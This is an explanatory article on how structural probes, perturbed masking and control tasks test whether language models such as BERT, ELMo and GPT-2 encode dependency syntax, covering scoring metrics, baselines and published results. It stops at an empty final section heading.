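# Structural probes and parameter-free probes: what each can show about syntax in language models

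## Parse trees, word vectors and three claims about a model

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. The text has no labels for subjects, objects or clauses. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and researchers have asked whether these vectors still contain the grammatical structure of the sentence. They test this with a probe, which is a procedure that extracts a chosen property, such as a parse tree, from a trained model's internal vectors or responses.

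*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) fits a linear map to sentences with annotated trees. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also probes for syntax, but fits nothing to annotated sentences. It builds a tree from how much hiding one word changes the model's prediction of another. The underlying disagreement is about how much of the resulting tree comes from the model and how much from the procedure.

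### Dependency trees and treebanks

A dependency tree describes a sentence by links between pairs of words. Each link runs from a head, the organizing word, to a dependent, which modifies or completes it. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), these links form a tree if exactly one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and a unique path leads from the root to each word. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. Here is one analysis of "The chef who ran to the store was out of food".

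| Word | Head | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The | chef | 2 |
| chef | was | 1 |
| who | ran | 3 |
| ran | chef | 2 |
| to | ran | 3 |
| the | store | 5 |
| store | to | 4 |
| was | (root) | 0 |
| out | was | 1 |
| of | out | 2 |
| food | of | 3 |

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. "Chef" and "was" are at distance 1, although five words stand between them. "Store" is next to "was" but at distance 4, because the path runs through "to", "ran" and "chef". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree's edges, since two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1. The distances don't give the direction of each edge, but depth does, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

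*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies Hewitt and Manning's paper, uses nearly the same sentence to explain why a network trained only on prediction might learn to encode syntax. The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. The story is therefore more likely to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than with the chef finding no food and trying the next store. Knowing the sentence's parse tree makes the continuation easier to predict.

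A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with parse trees. The usual one for English is the Penn Treebank. Its annotators marked phrases rather than dependencies, so researchers convert the phrases to dependencies with rules that pick a head word in each phrase. Universal Dependencies, an open community project, has almost 200 dependency treebanks in more than 100 languages.

The schemes disagree about which word is the head in some constructions. *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* (Schwartz, Abend and colleagues, 2011) collects the contested cases. For "in the house", one scheme makes the preposition the head, another makes the noun the head, and a third puts the determiner above the noun. Schemes also disagree about "can eat" and "John Doe". Such constructions are common. In the standard training sections of the Penn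 Treebank, 42.9% of the words belong to at least one contested structure, and two conversion schemes in common use at the time disagreed on 14.4% of the standard test section.

The table above makes prepositions the heads of their nouns. Universal Dependencies does the reverse, which would reduce the distance between "store" and "was" from 4 to 3 if nothing else changed. But it also makes a linking verb like "was" a dependent of the predicate that follows it, which puts "chef" and "was" two edges apart instead of one. A probe therefore tests for the tree that a particular scheme assigns to a sentence. Hewitt and Manning give this as a reason for predicting distances rather than heads, because vectors that differ from the treebank in how they attach a preposition can still encode roughly the same overall structure.

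### Word vectors and the models that produce them

Older word vectors, such as those of Word2Vec (2013), were static, meaning that each word had the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "store" therefore could not encode what "store" depends on in a particular sentence. Contextual vectors are computed from the whole text. A network takes the words *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ and returns vectors *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, one for each occurrence of a word. Each layer of the network computes new vectors from those of the layer below, and researchers usually probe one layer at a time. A vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger version and in ELMo. BERT splits some words into pieces, so Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of the pieces to get one per word.

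Most of the early results are about two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo uses LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running state, with one running forward and the other backward. BERT is a Transformer, which means each word's vector can draw directly on the vectors of other words, however far away. It is trained to predict 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sequence from the context on both sides, with most of those tokens replaced by a mask symbol.

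The models in general use today are mostly Transformers of another kind. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that they learn to predict the next word from the words before it. This changes where a probe can find a relation between two words. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "chef" is the same whatever follows, so any information linking "chef" to "was" must be in the vector for "was" or a later word. In BERT, it can be in the vector for either word.

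### Getting a tree from numbers, and a score from a tree

Neither probe produces a tree directly. What comes out is a number for each pair of words, and an algorithm then chooses the links. For distances the usual choice is the minimum spanning tree: the set of links that connects all the words, without loops, at the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to accept links from the shortest upwards and skip any link between words that already have a connection. Suppose a probe puts "ran" and "chef" at 0.9, "chef" and "was" at 1.2, and "ran" and "was" at 1.9. The first two links stay. The last would close a loop, so it goes. (Where a high number means a strong connection, as it does in perturbed masking, the algorithm looks for the largest total instead.)

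The commonest score for a predicted tree is the unlabeled attachment score, UAS, the share of words given the correct head. UUAS, the undirected version, is the share of annotated edges that the predicted tree recovers when direction is ignored, and it suits a minimum spanning tree, which has no directions. "It closed on Sunday", a sentence that Wu and colleagues discuss, shows how far the two can part. Let the treebank make "Sunday" the head of "on", and let the predicted tree make "on" the head of "Sunday":

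| Word | Annotated head | Predicted head |
|---|---|---|
| It | closed | closed |
| closed | (root) | (root) |
| on | Sunday | closed |
| Sunday | closed | on |

Two of the four words have the right head, so UAS is 50%. The annotated edges are It–closed, closed–Sunday and Sunday–on, and the prediction contains the first and last, so UUAS is 67%. Both scores are below 100% only because the prediction follows a different convention about prepositions.

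Schwartz and colleagues designed the neutral edge direction score, NED, for this situation. NED accepts a word's predicted head if it is the word's annotated head, its annotated dependent, or the head of its annotated head. "Sunday" passes because "on" is its annotated dependent, and "on" passes because "closed" is the head of its head, so NED is 100%. To see the effect on real text, they scored one annotation scheme against another on the same test section, treating one as a parser's output. The attachment score was 85.6%, an undirected score (counted per word, so slightly different from UUAS) was 90.3%, and NED was 95.3%. A parser that followed the other scheme perfectly would therefore lose more than 14 points of attachment score only because the schemes differ.

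NED is lenient enough to accept "big" as the head of "big house", although linguists widely agree that the head is "house". Its designers therefore recommend reporting it together with the attachment score. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) calls the measure too lenient and suggests that this may be why many researchers stayed with UAS despite knowing its faults. No later score has solved the problem. *THIVLVC* (2026), on parsing Latin, reports the same trouble with the word "unde", which can express a place of origin and serve as a logical connector at once. The treebank records one analysis, so a parser that chooses the other is marked wrong.

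All these scores measure only links. Hewitt and Manning add a score that covers every pair of words, the distance Spearman correlation (DSpr). For each word, it compares two rankings of the other words in the sentence, one by true tree distance from that word and one by predicted distance. The score is 1 when the rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. They average the results over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that the most common lengths do not dominate. Depth has two similar scores. NSpr is a rank correlation between true and predicted depth, and the other score is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

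A score means little without a baseline. The chain baseline links each word to the next. Direction aside, the predicted tree for "It closed on Sunday" is the same chain, so its UUAS of 67% is no evidence of syntax. On the Penn Treebank test set the chain reaches a UUAS of 48.9%, since about half of English dependencies join adjacent words. For directed scores the chain needs a direction, and in English the choice matters a good deal. On a treebank of 1,000 sentences, Wu and colleagues found a UAS of 35.0% when each word takes the next word as its head and 10.7% when it takes the previous one.

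The untrained-model baseline applies the same probe to a network with random weights, so its score cannot come from what the network learned. The score depends heavily on the probe. Hewitt and Manning put a random LSTM layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors and got a UUAS of 59.8%, well above the chain. Those vectors keep their trained values, so this baseline is only partly untrained. Wu and colleagues randomized BERT and got a UAS of 10.2%, far below the better of their two chains. The studies use different scores and treebanks, so each figure can be fairly compared only with its own study's chains. The contrast still makes sense, because a random layer mixes neighbouring words into each vector and a map fitted to thousands of annotated sentences can exploit that mixture, while perturbed masking has no fitted map to do so.

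### What "the model represents syntax" can mean

If a probe beats both baselines by a wide margin, a researcher might report that the model represents syntax, which could mean at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the tree is extractable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can read it from the vectors. The kind of probe must be specified because a good parser can compute the tree from the sentence alone. If any procedure counted as a probe, the tree would be extractable from every set of vectors that preserves the words and their order, including vectors from a network that has learned nothing. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that fitted probes in general show whether a model encodes a property in a way that the particular probe can extract, but not whether the model has learned the property.

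A different claim is that the model itself is tree-like, meaning that it combines words in a nested, branching way whether or not anyone has fitted a map to annotated trees. Millière describes one test of this, tree projection, which Murty and colleagues introduced in 2022. It measures how closely an explicitly tree-structured model can approximate a network's computations on a sentence. The tree need not match the treebank's, so a network could be tree-like and still score badly on UAS if it consistently grouped words under heads that no annotation scheme uses.

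The remaining claim is that the model uses the tree, meaning that its internal encoding of the tree affects its output. Reading the vectors, however accurately, shows only that they correlate with the tree. To test for use, one has to change the encoding and see whether the predictions change. On the philosophical account of representation that Millière draws on, a pattern of activity that carries information about a feature represents that feature only if the system also uses the information for its task and can get the feature wrong.

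A probe can extract syntactic information that a model does not use. In an imagined case, a left-to-right model chooses verb forms only by the nearest noun. An engineer runs a parser over every sentence and appends a block of extra numbers to each word's vector, arranged so that the squared distance between two blocks equals the tree distance between the words. The engineer also sets to zero every weight through which the block could influence the output. A linear map that keeps only the block now recovers every tree the parser produced, and if the parser is right, the UUAS is 100%. But after "The chef who ran to the stores", the model still puts more probability on "were" than on "was", because "stores" is the nearest noun, although in the completed sentence the probe links the verb to "chef". Deleting the block would not change any of the model's predictions. This case is artificial, but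 ordinary training does not guarantee that a network's later layers use everything the earlier ones compute.

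## Extractable by a linear map: the structural probe

To claim that the tree is extractable, one has to specify the kind of probe, and Hewitt and Manning use a linear map. A network's word vectors have to hold much more than syntax, such as what the words mean, so there is little reason to expect the plain distance between two vectors to match the distance between their words in the tree. The linear map keeps part of each vector and drops the rest. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls the claim that some such map makes the distances match the "syntax distance hypothesis".

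### One matrix for every sentence

The map is a matrix *B*, with as many columns as a word vector has numbers and *k* rows, where the researcher picks *k*. According to the hypothesis, there is a single *B* such that for any two words in any sentence

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

where *d* is the tree distance and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In words: subtract one word's vector from the other's, multiply by *B*, and square the length of the result.

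Take three words from the sentence about the chef, with invented three-number vectors: "The" = (1, 0, 5), "chef" = (0, 0, −3) and "ran" = (0, 1, 2). "Chef" is the head of the other two words. Let *B* be the matrix that keeps only the first two numbers of a vector.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance, raw vectors | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–chef | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| chef–ran | 1 | 26 | 1 |
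| The–ran | 2 | 11 | 2 |

The minimum spanning tree on the raw vectors is wrong. It links "The" to "ran" and "ran" to "chef" because the third number outweighs the other two. Once *B* removes the third number, the spanning tree is correct and all three distances are exact.

This would be easy for one sentence. If the three points do not lie on a line, some matrix can move them into any triangle, and so produce any of the three possible trees. The same is true of an 11-word sentence in BERT, because 11 vectors of 768 numbers almost always leave enough freedom to produce every possible tree on those words, including incorrect ones. The hypothesis is substantive only because it requires the same *B* to work for all sentences, including those not used to choose it.

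To find *B*, Hewitt and Manning run the network on the sentences of a treebank, leave the network's own weights alone, and adjust *B* by gradient descent to minimize

Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

The outer sum runs over sentences, the inner one over all pairs of words in a sentence, and |*s*| is the number of words. Dividing by |*s*|² stops long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating the loss. For the toy vectors without *B*, the errors are 64, 25 and 9, which add up to 98. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the loss is 196/9 ≈ 21.8. With *B*, the loss is 0. For a new sentence, the probe computes the distances between all pairs of words and takes the minimum spanning tree.

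Edge directions come from a separate depth probe, which uses its own matrix to fit the squared length ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² to the word's depth. If "chef" is the root of the three-word fragment, the toy matrix happens to fit the depths too, since the squared lengths are 0 for "chef" and 1 for the others. In general, one matrix won't fit both distances and depths, because adding the same vector to every word vector in a sentence changes the vectors' lengths but not the distances between them.

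### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it gave a better fit, and left the reason as an open question, but there is a geometric reason. In the full sentence, "chef" has three neighbours in the tree, "The", "ran" and "was", each at distance 1 from "chef" and distance 2 from one another. If ordinary distances had to match these tree distances, any two of the neighbours would have to sit on exactly opposite sides of "chef", leaving no place for the third, however many dimensions the space has.

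Squared distance avoids this problem. We can make every edge of the tree one unit long and perpendicular to all the others. The path from "store" to "was" has four edges, so the two points differ by one unit in each of four perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the tree distance. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) states that any tree with *n* nodes fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions in this way. The toy example is the case *n* = 3.

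With squared distances, the direct route between two points can be longer than a detour through a third, which cannot happen with a true distance. For example, points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between the endpoints. Hewitt and Manning point out that this does not affect the tree. The spanning tree depends only on the order of the pairs by distance, and taking square roots gives a true distance without changing that order.

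### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning fitted the probe on the Penn Treebank, converted to the Stanford Dependencies scheme, and scored it on the standard test section, ignoring punctuation. They did this for each layer of ELMo and BERT. Besides the chain, they used three baselines made from ELMo's context-free word vectors. The first, ELMo0, is the vectors themselves. Decay0 replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word. Proj0 feeds ELMo0 through the random LSTM layer.

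| Vectors | UUAS (%) | DSpr | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain baseline | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Proj0 (untrained LSTM layer) | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

ELMo0 does much worse than a plain chain because its vectors hold no information about position. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so their distance is 0 under every possible *B* and the spanning tree always joins them. Hewitt and Manning conclude from the low scores of ELMo0 and Decay0 that their probe cannot simply learn to parse on top of any informative vectors.

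The most informative comparison is between Proj0 and ELMo's layer 1, which have the same capacity but differ in training. Training adds 17 points of UUAS. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from Proj0 were mostly chains with simple deviations. The evidence for BERT is a little weaker because they didn't test a BERT with random weights, so the table compares BERT only with baselines built from ELMo.

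With ELMo0, the depth probe finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and a verb's vector is recognizable as a verb's in any context. The chain's 2.9% is therefore far too low a baseline for the depth probe. The choice of layer also depends on the score, since layer 15 of BERT-large has the better UUAS and layer 16 has the better DSpr.

All these figures come from probes with a square *B*, which has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 parameters for ELMo and BERT-large, and 768 × 768 = 589,824 for BERT-base. That is a lot for a probe meant to be simple. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) counts 800,466 edges between words in the training sections of the Penn Treebank, which is fewer than the number of parameters in the larger probe. This comparison somewhat overstates the probe's size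 relative to its training data, because the loss uses all pairs of words and not only the linked ones. Rotating the output of *B* also changes no distance, so the probe effectively has only about half as many parameters.

Hewitt and Manning gave a better answer by training probes with different values of *k*, the number of rows. Parsing accuracy stopped improving at a *k* of 64 or 128 in all three models. At *k* = 64, the probe has 65,536 parameters for BERT-large and 49,152 for BERT-base, so the high scores do not depend on a million free parameters. But 65,536 could still be enough to learn something about parsing from the treebank, which is the worry behind control tasks. A *k* of 64 is also geometrically plausible, because an exact fit for a tree of *n* words needs *n* − 1 perpendicular directions. That is enough dimensions for any sentence of up to 65 words, and sentences of more than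 50 are rare in the test data.

### From the score to the hypothesis

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave grounds to doubt that a UUAS of 82.5% confirms that squared distance approximates tree distance. They kept the matrix *B* and the distance it defines, so the number of parameters stayed the same, but trained the probe as a parser. For each training sentence, they computed the minimum spanning tree under the current *B*. The loss is the total predicted length of the annotated tree minus that of the spanning tree, and it reaches zero when the two trees are the same.

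Such a parser doesn't need to get the distances right. Suppose the distances under *B* were 10 between "The" and "chef", 10 between "chef" and "ran", and 11 between "The" and "ran". The spanning tree would be correct and the parser's loss would be 0, but the structural probe would be penalized because each distance is off by 9. Most of the word pairs in the structural probe's loss are not directly linked in the tree. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and only 19 of them are edges.

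Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the parser and the structural probe on multilingual BERT in nine languages, using treebanks from Universal Dependencies. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. They then built a tree from each set of predicted distances, measured new distances by counting edges along that tree, and computed DSpr again. The average gap shrank to 0.0006, now in the parser's favour. They used only the last layer, whereas the 2019 scores peak at lower layers, so the 11-point difference in UUAS may not be the same elsewhere.

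Hewitt and Manning had already answered a version of this criticism in 2019, when reviewers suggested probing for each word's head, as a parser does. They conceded that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better, but wrote that they wanted to test "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the distances between all pairs of words are a global property of the vector space. On this view, scoring below a parser on UUAS does not count against the structural probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply that nobody has shown why DSpr should matter more than UUAS, and that whoever proposes a new score has to justify it. They tentatively recommend UUAS.

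The defence seems right, but if the hypothesis is about all the distances, UUAS, the score people usually quote, does not test it. For three words whose true distances are 1, 1 and 2, predicted distances of 10, 10 and 11 give a UUAS of 100%. They also put the pairs in the right order, and DSpr measures only order, so both scores can be perfect even when the squared distances are far from the number of edges. A direct test would measure the average error, in edges, on unseen sentences. Hewitt and Manning show pictures in which the true and predicted distances look very alike, but they do not report this average.

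UUAS supports the more modest claim that a linear map can extract most edges from the vectors. The structural probe's score is a lower bound on how many, since training a map of the same form with a different loss recovered more. It would be wrong to call the space that *B* picks out *the* syntactic part of the model's vectors, because two reasonable losses lead to maps that behave differently.

(One reviewer of the parser paper objected that training on whole trees makes it impossible to tell whether the probe discovered trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into tables of distances. This is hard to dispute.)

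An average over all edges can also hide where a probe fails. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each grammatical relation separately. In their development data, four relations make up 42% of the edges: a preposition and the word it attaches to, a preposition and its object, a determiner and its noun, and a noun modifying another noun. Links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", make up under 1% and are among the relations the probe recovers worst. Missing all of them would lower a probe's UUAS by less than a point, even though how clauses nest is much of what people mean by hierarchical structure.

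### Does a non-linear probe find more?

The restriction to linear maps is a choice, and a network might encode trees in some other way. The difficulty with testing this is that non-linear probes tend to have many more parameters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, found a way around it using kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if a non-linear map had first moved them into another space. The matrix *B* stays the same size. Their most successful kernel, the radial basis function or RBF, replaces the squared distance by

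2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This quantity is close to 0 for words that *B* puts close together and levels off at 2 for words far apart. They tested it on the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages.

| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
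| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

UUAS rose significantly in all six. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They note that the RBF kernel resembles attention, which BERT's layers use to mix information between words, and speculate that this resemblance is why the kernel works.

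The conclusion does not follow, because the RBF quantity always increases with the linear squared distance, so for a given *B* the two put all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and DSpr depend only on that order. The matrix from a trained RBF probe would therefore give the same trees if it were used in the ordinary linear probe. The improvement must come from training, where the kernel leads to a different and better *B*. The likely reason, much as with the parser, is that the curve flattens out, so distant pairs have little influence and the fit concentrates on words that are close. White and colleagues give the same explanation for their mixed DSpr results.

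The polynomial kernel is a fairer test of non-linear encoding because it multiplies coordinates and can change the order of the pairs. Its UUAS was higher than the linear probe's in English and Tamil and lower in the other four languages.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) uses a probe that measures distances in hyperbolic rather than Euclidean space. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows with depth in a tree. The paper suggests that Euclidean probes may underestimate the syntax in BERT. That is possible, but hyperbolic space also makes trees easier to fit, so a higher score is informative only when compared with baselines probed in the same space.

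### Adding direction and labels

The structural probe gives neither the direction of an edge nor the relation it stands for, such as subject or object. Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) recovered direction by combining it with the depth probe, in a method called DirProbe. In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) recover both direction and labels, with fewer parameters. Their DepProbe has two matrices. One is the usual *B*, with 128 rows. The other maps a single word's vector to probabilities for the 37 relations the word could have to its head, including being the root.

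DepProbe builds a tree starting from the word most likely to be the root. At each step, it finds the closest pair of words with one inside the tree and one outside, and attaches the outside word to the inside one. Edges point away from the root, and each new word gets its most probable label. DepProbe's two matrices have about 127,000 parameters in total, compared with 197,000 for DirProbe and 183 million for a full parser that also retrains BERT.

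Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested all three on 13 languages. When training and test data were in the same language, DepProbe gave 67% of words the right head on average, compared with 70% for DirProbe and 91% for the parser. The labeled attachment score (LAS), which also requires the right relation, was 60% for DepProbe and 88% for the parser. However, the labels depend on one word's vector, not on the pair, so a probe can label "the" as a determiner without any information about which noun it belongs to.

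The Polar Probe does assign each relation label to a specific pair of words. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) note that distances cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", so they also use the direction of the difference *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ). A second term in the loss pushes edges with the same relation to lie along the same line and edges with different relations to lie at right angles. After training, they average the edges of each type. A new edge gets the label of the type whose average vector it lines up with best, and whether it points with or against that vector shows which word is the head.

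*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, mentions the same idea as a possible explanation of why the structural probe works: the difference between two mapped vectors may encode the relation between the words. This explanation can't be exact. In "big red house", both adjectives modify "house", so if both edges had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "red" would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2. Perfect distances therefore need a separate direction for each edge in the sentence, which conflicts with the shared direction for each relation that perfect labels need. The Polar Probe has to compromise between the two, but this seems to do little harm to its distances in practice, as its UUAS is about the same as the structural probe's.

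Diego-Simón and colleagues used AUC to measure how well direction separates the relations. AUC is 50% at chance and 100% when edges of the same type are always more alike than edges of different types. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw vectors without a probe 80%, and the structural probe 74%, so fitting distances alone makes the relations harder to tell apart by direction. On a model with random weights, the Polar Probe scored 50%, which is good evidence that the labels do not come from the fitted matrix alone.

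### Which models researchers have probed

The Polar Probe results also cover two larger left-to-right models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. On English web text, LAS was 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.2% for BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters. All three models peaked at layer 16. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, fitted structural probes to the same three models and found that the probes were biased towards linking words that are close together.

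Vigneaux and colleagues made the widest recent comparison of models on the original study's treebank. They used a probe matrix with 64 rows throughout and evaluated each model at the point where it scored best on the development section.

| Model | Context each word's vector can use | Peak UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | both sides | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | left only | 78.3 |
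| GPT-2 | left only | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 76.2 |

They also probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on sentences with their words in random order. It scored 9.3%, no better than guessing, since a random tree for a 20-word sentence would get 10% of the edges right on average. This supports the view that the fitted map cannot produce trees by itself, but the score is strangely low. ELMo's context-free vectors, which also lack word order, scored 26.8% in 2019, so missing word order may not fully explain the result.

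The method has hardly changed. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes the same loss and the same 64 rows, with a separate probe for each layer. Fitting a probe requires access to a model's internal vectors, which outside researchers do not have for most commercial systems.

The table is not a reliable ranking of how much syntax each model has learned. BERT-base does better than a model with more than fifty times its parameters, but the probe puts left-to-right models at a disadvantage. It compares two words' vectors, and in a left-to-right model only the later word's vector can reflect the link between them. That might explain the results for GPT-2 and GPT-J, but not for ModernBERT, which can use context on both sides and still comes last.

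## Learned by the probe or present in the model: control tasks and selectivity

The structural probe fits its matrix to about 40,000 annotated sentences, so part of what it recovers may come from the annotations rather than from the language model. Every probe with fitted parameters has this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed gauging it by training the same probe on a task whose answers are random and measuring how well it does.

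### The argument that the probe learns the task

The argument starts from the premise that a word's vector still identifies the word. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested this by training small classifiers to name a word from its vector, with 8,282 words to choose from. ELMo's context-free vectors depend only on the word itself, and from these the classifier was right 85% of the time, which is probably close to the highest accuracy it can reach. It reached 81% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 73% on the second. The vectors also hold information about neighbouring words. At BERT's best layers, a classifier named the next word correctly 62% of the time and the previous word 51% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24% for words two positions away and 15% for words three positions away.

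A probe with enough flexibility and enough annotated examples can learn any mapping from words to labels, including the one that a parser computes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an article on the same work as Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares the probed model to a camera. A neural network can learn to label a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognize objects.

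High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the language model organized its vectors by the property. Suppose a model's vectors separate verbs from all other words, but do not separate nouns from adjectives. A probe can memorize from the treebank that "chef" is a noun and "hungry" an adjective, and combine this with the separation of verbs in the vectors. It will assign all three tags correctly, and a researcher will credit the model with a noun-adjective distinction that came from the annotators.

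Both premises hold only within limits. Information about the context fades with distance, and real probes have limited capacity and limited data, so the practical question is how much a particular probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* argues that a good probing score can support the claim that a property is extractable under specific conditions. The vectors must have features that predict the property, a stated family of functions must be able to extract them after a stated kind of training on a stated dataset, and the result must carry over to new examples and beat a baseline.

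### How a control task works

A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as a linguistic task, but it assigns each word type an output at random. A word type is a word considered apart from its occurrences, so "the chef ran to the store" has two occurrences of the type "the". For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw one of the treebank's 45 tags for each type, with common tags more likely, and give that tag to every occurrence of the type.

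The linguistic task for edges is to identify each word's head. The control task assigns each word type one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. Assigning a random position in the sentence would not work, because sentences differ in length. The table applies the three rules to two sentences, using invented assignments and ignoring capital letters.

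| Word type | Real tag | Control tag | Control rule | Control head in "The chef ran to the store" | Control head in "The owner ran to the chef" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | adverb | last word | store | chef |
| chef | noun | verb | itself | chef | chef |
| ran | verb | determiner | first word | The | The |
| to | preposition | noun | itself | to | to |
| store | noun | adjective | first word | The | – |
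| owner | noun | verb | last word | – | chef |

No language model can have learned a control task's tags in advance, because they are assigned at random. "Chef" and "store" are both nouns and have similar vectors, but this doesn't help the probe because their control tags differ. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize that word's tag.

If the first sentence is the training data and the second is the test, a probe can label five of the six test words correctly by memorizing the training words. "Owner" is new, so the probe can only guess among the three rules, with a one-in-three chance of being right. In general, the ceiling on control task accuracy is the share of test words whose types occurred in the training data, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly by chance.

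Selectivity is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on its control task. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high selectivity, because if a probe cannot memorize arbitrary answers, its linguistic accuracy must come from something other than memorization.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, using Penn Treebank data. The simplest probe for tags is linear, so each tag's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector. The simplest probe for edges is bilinear. It scores each word *j* as a possible head of word *i* by *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, where *A* is a fitted matrix, and picks the word with the highest score. They compared both with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

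| Task and probe | Linguistic task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. In its table of results, that figure belongs to a bilinear probe trained with dropout.)

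For tags, the hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on the control task by 21.6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain may come from the MLP's greater flexibility rather than from extra information it finds in the vectors. For edges, the MLP is more accurate on random answers than on real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy alone is weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity measures what a probe could memorize, though, which may differ from what it did memorize. For tags, Zhang and Bowman (2018) provide a more direct check in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They gave every word in the same treebank its most frequent tag in the training data, which was right 89.9% of the time. A probe that only memorized word types could hardly do much better, however large its hidden layer. Both of Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes score about 97%, so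 both, even the one with a selectivity of only 4.5, must use something besides the word type.

It would also be a mistake to compare selectivity across tasks. The bilinear probe's 6.6 looks poor beside the linear probe's 26.0, but the control for edges is easier. The probe has to remember one of three rules per word type where the tagging control has 45 tags, and the first and last words are easy to find. (The last "word" of a treebank sentence is usually a full stop.)

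### Making a probe more selective

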